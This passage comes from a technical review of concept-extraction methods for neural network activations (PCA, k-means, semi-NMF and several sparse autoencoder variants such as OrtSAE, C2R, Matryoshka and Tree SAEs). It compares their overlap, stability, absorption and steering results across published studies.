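where the rows of C are the cluster centres, each row of W contains the weights for one concept, and Λ allows small departures from the weighted averages. The strict version sets Λ to zero, while the relaxed version limits its size. Training changes W and Λ but leaves C fixed. The encoder can be that of any SAE, and here it was a top-k SAE's.

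The relaxed version explained almost as much variance as the top-k SAE and was much more stable. Some of this stability may come from how training starts. In the published code, each concept starts at one of the cluster centres, so if all four runs used the same centres, they also started with the same dictionary. Computing new centres for each run would be a stronger test of stability.

The paper also includes a theorem on stability, but it doesn't explain this result. The theorem limits how much the dictionaries from two runs can differ. Even when both runs use identical data, that limit is as large as the greatest possible difference between any two sets of weighted averages. The case for the method's stability therefore depends on the experiments.

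#### Whether low rank shows structure or redundancy

Fel and colleagues count lower stable rank and lower effective rank as improvements. They argue that a dictionary with fewer effective dimensions may reflect hierarchies, or concepts built from shared parts. But they also count lower coherence as an improvement, because high coherence suggests that several entries represent nearly the same feature.

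These preferences conflict. By the limits above, 2,000 unit vectors with a stable rank near 5 must overlap substantially on average. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* instead treats a higher stable rank as better. By that standard, the same numbers would make semi-NMF the most redundant method in the comparison and the archetypal SAE more redundant than the ordinary SAEs.

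Fel and colleagues say that the more structured dictionary is preferable when two solutions reconstruct the data about equally well. This is a weak argument for semi-NMF, which explained much less variance than the SAEs did. Its low rank could mean that it left out many directions in which the activations vary.

Their argument is stronger for the relaxed archetypal SAE, which explained 89% of the variance with a stable rank of only 5.9. Its effective rank was 310, not far below the top-k SAE's 372. Its concepts therefore seem to share one strong direction but otherwise spread out widely. The shared direction could be a general feature of image patches, or a result of building every concept from averages of real activations.

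Subtracting the average concept vector from every concept and recomputing both ranks would help distinguish these explanations. If the stable rank rose sharply, most of the apparent structure would be a single component that all the concepts share. If it stayed low, the concepts would more likely fall into several related groups.

The researchers show some clusters that make sense. In an archetypal dictionary of 16,000 concepts, one cluster included hands in pockets and hands resting on another person, and another included the ears, eyebrows and cheeks of animals. Such concepts overlap but would be useful to keep apart. But the examples cover only three clusters, so we can't tell from them how much of the overlap is meaningful.

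### Recovering known objects

Overlap has no single correct interpretation, so it helps to test the methods on images whose contents are known. Fel and colleagues created twelve artificial datasets, each with 9 to 20 objects of one type, such as gems, birds or playing cards. Each image combined four objects from its dataset. The researchers passed the images through a vision model and factorised its activations, giving each dictionary as many concepts as its dataset had objects.

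They then looked for the concept and activation threshold that best predicted whether each object was in an image. The score is the average accuracy across objects:

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

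Most objects are absent from any given image, so these accuracies should be compared with the baseline of always predicting "absent". If each image contains four different objects from a set of 16, this baseline is right 75% of the time, compared with 56% for a set of 9 and 80% for a set of 20. K-means may therefore do little better than the baseline, and semi-NMF's lead over k-means is larger than it first appears. K-means does badly here because it represents each image with one concept, although every image contains four objects.

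As with the CLIPScores, PCA's negative activations may make its score slightly too low, because the test counts an object as present only when an activation is above a threshold. Allowing both signs might be enough to close the 0.03 gap to semi-NMF on DINOv2.

The test measures redundancy only indirectly, because it doesn't directly penalize duplicates and the same concept can be the best match for several objects. But each dictionary has only as many concepts as there are objects, so a duplicate leaves some object without a concept of its own. On this test, semi-NMF separates objects at least as well as PCA and better than k-means, while the archetypal SAE does much better than all three.

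### Why semi-NMF does well with 20 concepts and badly with 2,000

The DINOv2 results seem to contradict those of Parekh and colleagues, who found that semi-NMF concepts share few words. But both sets of numbers could be correct, because the studies differ in at least four ways:

| | Parekh and colleagues | *Archetypal SAE* |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and dimensions | 20 concepts in 4,096 dimensions | 2,000 concepts in 768 dimensions |
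| Measure | Average share of words in common | Cosine of the most similar pair |
| Data | A few thousand vectors for one word | Hundreds of millions of image patches |
| Training | Factorises one small matrix | Gradient descent on a very large dataset |

The difference in measures alone could produce the conflict. Suppose a dictionary of 20 concepts contains one exact duplicate and no other shared words. Its coherence is 1, the highest possible value, but its word overlap is only 2 × (1/19)/20, or about 0.005. That is close to PCA's overlap for "dog" and much lower than semi-NMF's.

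Dictionary size probably also matters. Twenty vectors can fit in 4,096 dimensions without overlapping, and each has to cover a large part of the data. In 768 dimensions, 2,000 vectors must overlap somewhat, but the Welch bound is far below 0.999, so lack of room doesn't explain a coherence that high. More likely, the dictionary had more entries than were useful in training.

To find out which difference matters most, someone could run semi-NMF on the same activations with 20, 200 and 2,000 concepts and compute both measures each time. Parekh and colleagues only varied the number of concepts from 10 to 50, which is too small a range to tell. For now, the results support the claim that semi-NMF gives less redundant concepts than k-means in small dictionaries about a single word, but not in large dictionaries that cover everything a model represents.

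### Semi-NMF inside language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the MLP layers of language models. An MLP layer expands the residual stream into a longer list of neuron activations. Shafran and colleagues factorised these activations into 100 to 400 concepts and kept only the largest entries of each concept vector. Each concept is therefore a small group of neurons that tend to be active together.

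They compared semi-NMF with two sets of SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The first set contained large public SAEs trained on MLP layer outputs. The second contained small SAEs trained on the same data as semi-NMF, with the same number of concepts.

To test whether concepts respond to the right text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each concept from the inputs that activate it most, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the semi-NMF concepts responded more strongly to the fitting sentences than to the neutral ones. Overall, semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs and better than the small SAEs.

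A second test measured whether adding a concept to the model's activations changes what the model writes. The model continued the phrase "I think that" while the researchers added or subtracted the concept at seven strengths, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was. They kept the best result for each concept. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer they tested. It also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept.

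These results show that semi-NMF can find useful concepts in language models, but not that its dictionaries are less redundant. Both tests score one concept at a time, so a dictionary with many copies of a good concept would score very well. The comparison with small SAEs may also be unfair, because SAEs usually learn from far more data than a factorisation of this size needs. Shafran and colleagues did not test PCA because earlier studies had found that it steers models less well than SAEs.

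#### Concepts that share neurons

Shafran and colleagues examined overlap for one group of concepts, the days of the week. They took each concept's most important neurons and counted how many each pair of concepts shared. The seven days had a core set of neurons in common but shared few with randomly chosen concepts. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

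To find out what the shared neurons do, the researchers increased their activations in GPT-2 Large. This raised the model's scores for all seven days as the next word by 4.7 to 6.0. They then increased the activations of only the neurons unique to one day. This raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores, with two exceptions: Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's score, and Saturday's raised Sunday's.

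For these concepts, the overlap reflects how the network works. A dictionary with perpendicular vectors for the seven days would hide their common part. When Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the concept vectors, with fewer concepts each time, it merged individual days into groups such as "weekend" and then into a general concept for days. But the days of the week are an unusually clear example, and the researchers did not report how much of the overlap in the whole dictionary has a similar explanation.

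Their dictionaries also had fewer than 500 concepts, far fewer than most SAEs have. Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small tests but note that systematic large-scale comparisons "remain limited". They also report that PCA did worse than most other methods in recent tests of detecting and steering concepts, although it beat SAEs in some tests of locating where a model stores a concept.

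### The three methods and SAEs on each measure

PCA's concepts overlap the least, but it can't provide more concepts than there are dimensions, and its concepts don't describe inputs as well. Semi-NMF is the better choice for a small dictionary of distinct concepts that people can understand. K-means is simple and appears stable, but its concepts share the most words and may also share a large mean vector.

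The studies used different models and data, so the scores below are comparable only within a row. For word overlap, coherence, reconstruction error and instability, lower is better. A dash means the study did not test the method.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | Semi-NMF | Ordinary SAEs | Archetypal SAE | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 20 concepts | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.16 | – | – | Parekh and colleagues |
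| Coherence, 2,000 concepts | – | – | 0.999 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.97 | Fel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Stable rank, 2,000 concepts | – | – | 5.4 | 87 to 142 | 5.9 | Fel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Stability across seeds | – | – | 0.93 | 0.54 to 0.71 | 0.93 | Fel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Variance explained | – | – | 67% | 84% to 90% | 89% | Fel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Known objects, DINOv2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.95 | Fel and colleagues, 2025 |
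| Reconstruction error, ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 (NMF) | – | – | Fel and colleagues, 2023 |
| Instability across subsets, ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 (NMF) | – | – | Fel and colleagues, 2023 |

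## Whether a lower overlap score means better concepts

A dictionary's vectors can have no geometric overlap without representing meaningful concepts. For example, we could randomly rotate the 768 perpendicular axes of GPT-2 Small's activation space. The rotated vectors would have a coherence of zero and the highest possible stable and effective ranks. They would also reconstruct every input exactly if we allowed negative activations. But each vector would be a random mix of neurons, so we would have no reason to expect it to match anything a person could name.

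*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) describes a supervised method that starts from such a rotation, when all the directions are "equally meaningless". Training adjusts the rotation until swapping the values along some directions between two prompts has the intended effect on the model's answer. The paper uses the trained directions as the standard for SAEs. The vectors are perpendicular before and after training, so every cosine-based overlap score stays at zero, although only the trained directions are useful.

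Word overlap has the same weakness. PCA's concepts shared very few words, but those words described the images only slightly better than random words did.

### How forcing right angles can distort concepts

Low overlap can also make a dictionary worse if the network's own concepts are not perpendicular. Suppose a network represents "dog" with a vector at 0 degrees and "wolf" with one at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5. If we insist on a right angle and turn both vectors by the same amount, they end up at −15 and 75 degrees. The overlap score falls from 0.5 to 0, but the activations change too:

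| Input | Activations with the true vectors | Activations with the perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dog only | "Dog": 1, "wolf": 0 | "Dog": 0.97, "wolf": 0.26 |
| Wolf only | "Dog": 0, "wolf": 1 | "Dog": 0.26, "wolf": 0.97 |
| Both | "Dog": 1, "wolf": 1 | "Dog": 1.22, "wolf": 1.22 |

A photograph that contains only a dog now activates "wolf" at 0.26. No encoder could avoid this and still rebuild the input exactly, because only one combination of the two perpendicular vectors does so. If the SAE could use only one concept per input, "wolf" would stay inactive, but the reconstruction would miss 7% of the input's squared length.

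Interventions also have unintended effects. The new "wolf" vector equals 1.12 times the true "wolf" vector minus 0.30 times the true "dog" vector, so adding it to the network's activations also subtracts some of the true "dog" vector.

An ordinary sparsity penalty would work against this change. If every input contains just one of the two concepts, the activations add up to 1 with the true vectors and 1.22 with the perpendicular ones. An extra penalty equal to the squared cosine would be 0.25 for the true pair and 0 for the perpendicular pair. The perpendicular pair would then have the lower total penalty if the extra penalty's weight were more than about 0.9 times that of the sparsity penalty.

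### When low overlap does signal correct concepts

Overlap is more informative for comparing dictionaries that were not trained to have low overlap. The best evidence comes from *Sparse but Wrong*, which studies how many concepts an SAE should activate per input. Its main synthetic dataset has 50 known concepts with perpendicular vectors in 100 dimensions. The most common concept is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, with an average of 11 active per input. Some concepts tend to occur together, and others tend to exclude each other.

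An SAE that activated 11 concepts per input recovered all 50 correctly. With five active, every entry mixed several concepts, and with 18 active, many entries were correct but others still mixed concepts. The mean absolute cosine between decoder vectors was lowest with 11 active.

A smaller experiment with five perpendicular concepts shows why. On average, two concepts are active per input, and the first tends to occur with each of the other four. When the researchers allowed the SAE 1.8 active concepts per input instead of 2, the entries for the other four each took on some of the first concept's direction. This let the SAE partly reconstruct the first concept when its own entry was inactive. When the first concept tended to be absent if the others were present, their entries took on a negative amount of its direction.

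This mixing raises the overlap of many pairs at once. If each of the four entries adds 0.3 times the first concept's vector to its own, its cosine with the first becomes 0.29 and its cosine with each of the other three becomes 0.08. The mean over all ten pairs rises from 0 to 0.16.

Here, the overlap score would identify the correct dictionary, but reconstruction error would lead to the wrong choice. In the larger dataset, the trained SAE limited to five active concepts had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct vectors and the same limit had an error of 4.88.

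However, the true concepts in these experiments are perpendicular, so any mixing has to increase overlap. In the "dog" and "wolf" example, the vectors at −15 and 75 degrees are also mixtures of the true concepts, but they overlap less than the vectors in the correct dictionary. The score can identify the right dictionary only if the network's concepts are close to perpendicular, or if their true overlap is small compared with the overlap that mixing adds.

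#### Results on language models

The true concepts of a language model are unknown, so the researchers compared overlap scores with sparse probing results. Sparse probing tests how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled property of a text from the activations of only a few concepts. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and ran more than 100 probing tasks.

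On both models, overlap rose sharply when the SAE activated too few concepts, and probing worked best just before this rise, at around 200 active concepts. The overlap curve had a clear minimum on Llama, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range, so its lowest point there was not very informative.

The score is therefore better for ruling out a number of active concepts that is much too low than for choosing an exact number. This is still useful because many public SAEs activate fewer than 100 concepts. At high numbers, the score matched probing results less well, perhaps because no single number suits every entry. With 750 active concepts on layer 12 of Gemma, some entries seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. The researchers recommend using the score alongside probing where labelled tests exist. The score may be most valuable in fields such as biology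 and chemistry, which often lack labelled tests.

### Training SAEs to have distinct concepts

Other researchers try to reduce overlap during training. They need separate evidence that the concepts have improved, because a penalty on overlap can lower the overlap score without making the concepts' meanings more distinct.

#### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, start from a BatchTopK SAE and penalise each decoder vector for its similarity to its nearest neighbour. The extra term in the training objective is

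γ × the average over all i of (maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

where γ is 0.25 in their main experiments. A dictionary of 65,536 entries has about 2.1 billion pairs, so at each training step they divide the entries at random into eight groups and look for neighbours only within each group. Two near-duplicates have about a one in eight chance of meeting at any step, and over a long run they meet often. *Superposition Without Interference?* instead adds up the squared dot products of all pairs, which also penalises vectors that point in opposite directions.

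Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with other SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives their results for layer 20 of each model with 70 active concepts per input:

| Model | SAE | Mean highest cosine | Absorption rate | Spurious-correlation score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 | 81.1% |
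| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 | 83.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.191 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 76.2% |

A low absorption rate is better, and so is a high spurious-correlation score. The spurious-correlation score measures whether researchers can remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession, by switching off the relevant concepts.

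OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK in both tests and explained only 0.7 percentage points less of the variance. Its vectors also overlapped less than the Matryoshka SAE's, but it did worse than the Matryoshka SAE in both tests. On Gemma, its absorption rate was about six times the Matryoshka SAE's. OrtSAE penalizes high decoder cosines, but absorption can happen even when the cosine is low, as the example of "short" and "starts with S" showed.

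If 65,536 vectors were drawn at random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, each vector's highest cosine with another would average about 0.09. A dictionary of random vectors would therefore have a lower overlap score than OrtSAE, even though OrtSAE's training lowers that score.

The same baseline weakens another result. Korznikov and colleagues call a concept unique if its cosine with every concept in a comparison SAE is below 0.2. By this standard, 9% of OrtSAE's concepts were unique, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. This shows that OrtSAE uses directions that BatchTopK doesn't, but nearly all random vectors would also pass this test.

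The OrtSAE paper also reports that OrtSAE's decoder vectors were harder for a meta-SAE to rebuild from shared pieces. This measure differs from the one in the penalty, but it doesn't independently test whether the concepts are meaningful, because random vectors would be hard to rebuild too. Individual examples are more persuasive. One BatchTopK entry fired only on the word "Queen", and its vector was nearly a sum of two OrtSAE vectors, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

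#### A penalty that may not matter

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* combines an overlap penalty with a new hierarchical SAE, in which each general concept has its own small SAE for specific cases. The small SAE runs only when the general concept is active, and then activates one specific concept. For example, a general concept for marriage has specific ones for divorce and engagement.

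For m general concepts with encoder matrix E and decoder matrix D, the penalty is

‖ED − diag(ED)‖ / (m² − m)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each off-diagonal entry of ED is the dot product of one concept's encoder vector with another's decoder vector. If all of these are zero, adding one concept to the activations doesn't change the readings of the others. The researchers hoped that this would discourage duplicates, such as several entries for "dog".

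They trained the hierarchical SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with a top-k SAE. The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better, showed less absorption and had fewer duplicates across languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active concepts on the last token. English and French versions of a passage shared about 3.8 of these eight, compared with 3.1 for the top-k SAE, and the gain was similar for all six pairs of languages.

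The penalty probably contributed little to the hierarchical SAE's good results. When the researchers trained the model with and without it on Gemma's output word vectors, they saw no obvious difference in how interpretable the concepts were. They kept the penalty because it reduced the number of dead entries. They judged these results by eye and did not repeat the absorption and language tests without the penalty, so its effect on those tests is unknown.

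#### Consistency across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that SAEs split and absorb concepts because their sparsity rules consider each input separately. Suppose a concept is active with strength 1 on four inputs. One entry could represent it on all four, or two entries could each represent it on two. Both arrangements have one active entry per input and a total activation of 4, so a standard SAE's sparsity rules don't favor the first.

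C2R looks at each entry's activations across a whole batch and takes the square root of the sum of their squares. A single entry for the concept has a value of √4 = 2, while two entries have √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. Penalising these values therefore favours a single entry. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, the method applies the penalty only to each entry i and its nearest neighbour j, and weights it by their squared cosine:

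penalty = the average over all i of cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here zᵢ lists entry i's activations over the batch, and the weight is zero if the cosine is negative. An SAE can lower this penalty either by using its entries more consistently or by lowering the cosines between their decoder vectors. C2R thus trains for low cosines as well, though less strongly for entries that are rarely active.

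Jin and colleagues prove that the unweighted part of the penalty discourages splitting and absorption. The proof assumes a condition on how strong the general concept is relative to what the specific one adds. This condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked, and the other pairs showed little absorption.

#### Concepts in levels

Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries without an overlap penalty. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, their mean highest cosine was less than half that of BatchTopK SAEs. However, their reconstruction is less accurate, and Korznikov and colleagues estimate that they need about 50% more computation. The smallest dictionaries can also merge concepts that often occur together, because they have too few entries to represent each one separately.

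Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, make the levels explicit. Each entry can have a parent at a lower level, and it can be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, training penalises the reconstruction error after each level:

error = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖² + …

where x̂₁ is the contribution of the first level, x̂₂ that of the second, and so on. During training, the method moves dead entries to parents that are often active or have large errors.

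Cao and colleagues show why firing patterns are not enough to identify a parent. In one case, an entry for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever another entry fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a test based only on firing counted the time entry as the political entry's parent. They therefore also train a linear probe to find the child concept's direction, and require both the parent's and the child's decoder vectors to be among the five that best match that direction.

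The parent and child vectors can both pass this test without overlapping. If "dog" is (1, 0) and the child entry for what distinguishes poodles from other dogs is (0, 1), each has a cosine of 0.71 with the full "poodle" direction, (1, 1). A child entry at (1, 1) would also pass, even though it overlaps with "dog", so the test allows overlap but doesn't favor it.

On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs contained many more valid pairs than the other SAEs. Their absorption was about as low as that of Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better. But they also had many more dead entries, and their concepts overlapped slightly more at most sparsity levels.

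The comparison also included MP-SAE, which had recovered an artificial hierarchy well in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. On GPT-2 Small it had the best reconstructions, but its vectors overlapped more than the top-k SAE's, its concepts were harder to interpret, and it showed more absorption. High overlap did accompany worse concepts in this case.

### Which gains appear on independent tests

The tests differ in how closely they resemble what each method trains for. OrtSAE and C2R both penalise the highest cosine directly, so their low overlap is expected. Absorption is a better test because it uses labelled examples that the SAEs never see in training, although C2R was designed with absorption in mind. Interventions resemble the training objective least, since they measure what happens when researchers switch concepts off.

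Jin and colleagues ran all of these tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 active concepts per input:

| SAE | Mean highest cosine | Absorption rate | Spurious-correlation score | Targeted-removal score | Output preserved | Dead entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.962 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.960 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.962 | 4.61% |
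| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.963 | 0.90% |

The targeted-removal score is high if switching off the concepts for one category harms detection of that category but not of others. "Output preserved" measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions when it replaces the real activations. The best score is 1.

All three methods beat BatchTopK on absorption and on removing spurious correlations, so their gains go beyond the overlap score that the penalty directly lowers. OrtSAE's gain in targeted removal was negligible. The Matryoshka SAE had the most overlap of the three but did best on all three independent tests. C2R had the lowest overlap but nearly twice the Matryoshka SAE's absorption.

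The absorption rates are averages over five training runs. The 95% confidence intervals for OrtSAE and C2R overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The Matryoshka SAE's interval lies below both. Jin and colleagues set it aside as less faithful to the original model, but it was only 0.003 behind C2R in faithfulness. The order for absorption was the same on Llama 3 8B. On Qwen3-8B, C2R had slightly less absorption than the Matryoshka SAE, but every method's rate was below 1%.

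Other tests showed no clear gain. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, OrtSAE did about as well as BatchTopK at sparse probing and on RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes. In both studies, a language model given written descriptions of the concepts could predict when they would fire about equally well for all these SAEs.

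#### Whether lower overlap causes the gains

Jin and colleagues also varied the weight of their penalty and removed parts of it, which helps separate overlap from the other effects of training:

| Version | Mean highest cosine | Absorption rate | Interpretability score | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (BatchTopK) | 0.332 | 0.199 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Weight 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.193 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
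| Weight 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Weight 1 | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.941 | 0.963 |
| Weight 5 (the standard C2R) | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Weight 10 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
| Penalty on all pairs, not only neighbours | 0.566 | 0.026 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| Penalty without the cosine weighting | 0.433 | 0.052 | 0.987 | 0.844 |

Overlap and absorption both fall as the weight rises. They also move together in OrtSAE. When Korznikov and colleagues divided its entries into 64 groups instead of 4, the penalty missed more neighbours, the mean highest cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.20, and the absorption rate rose from about 0.15 to 0.20. The overlap score can therefore be a reasonable guide to absorption within one method.

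The last two rows do not follow this pattern. The version that penalised all pairs had far more overlap than BatchTopK but less than half the absorption of the standard C2R, so low absorption does not require low overlap.

Lower overlap doesn't always mean better interpretability either. Among the standard versions, interpretability was highest at a weight of 0.5 and declined as overlap fell further. The version with the highest interpretability score overall preserved the model's output worst, so easily described concepts don't guarantee a good dictionary.

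### Correct directions that never activate

An SAE's decoder vectors can point in the right directions even if its encoder doesn't activate them at the right times. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested this using a small network trained to compress 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions, which it did well for 22 of them. Bal then trained two top-k SAEs with 128 entries each on the compressed activations. One activated 4 entries per input and recovered the concepts well. The other activated 13 and was deliberately poor.

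Researchers often count a known concept as recovered if some decoder vector has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. Bal applied this rule and then ran three further checks on each match:

1. Present inputs that contain only this concept, and count how often the matching entry fires.
2. Set the entry's activation to zero, and compare the drop in the network's output for this concept with the change in its other outputs.
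3. Activate the entry when the concept is absent, and see whether the output for the concept rises more than the others do.

In the first run, 17 of the 22 matching entries in the poor SAE never fired when their concepts were present. The abstract describes this 77% as a share of the concepts that passed the 0.90 threshold, but the detailed results identify only one of the 17 as passing. A second run, with stricter control of randomness, gives more relevant figures. In the poor SAE, 18 concepts passed, and 3 of their entries never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 concepts passed, and 2 of their entries never fired, although both had cosines above 0.999.

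In the good SAE, this happened because the network had stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions. For example, concepts 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned a single entry for the line they share, and because activations cannot be negative, the entry fired for concept 1 but never for concept 8. Setting the entry's activation to zero had no effect on concept 8 because it was already zero. Manually making the activation negative did raise the output for concept 8, so the entry could still be used to steer that concept even though it could not detect it.

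Opposite pairs seem to explain all five silent matches in the second run, and a signed cosine would have rejected them. It would not help with the other cause that Bal found, which occurred in the poor SAE, where an entry has the right direction but the encoder repeatedly selects other entries because they are stronger. The cosine was also less informative in that SAE. Among entries that did fire, its correlation with the logarithm of the second check's result was 0.47, compared with 0.86 in the good SAE.

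These results concern how well decoder vectors match known concepts, not how much the vectors overlap with one another. But an overlap score calculated from the decoder has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on the encoder. Two SAEs could have identical, perpendicular decoder vectors, and one could still activate the wrong concepts on every input.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small using 83 concepts described by sets of example prompts. Only 7 concepts passed the threshold, and the entry for one of them never fired. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is. A few entries were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.
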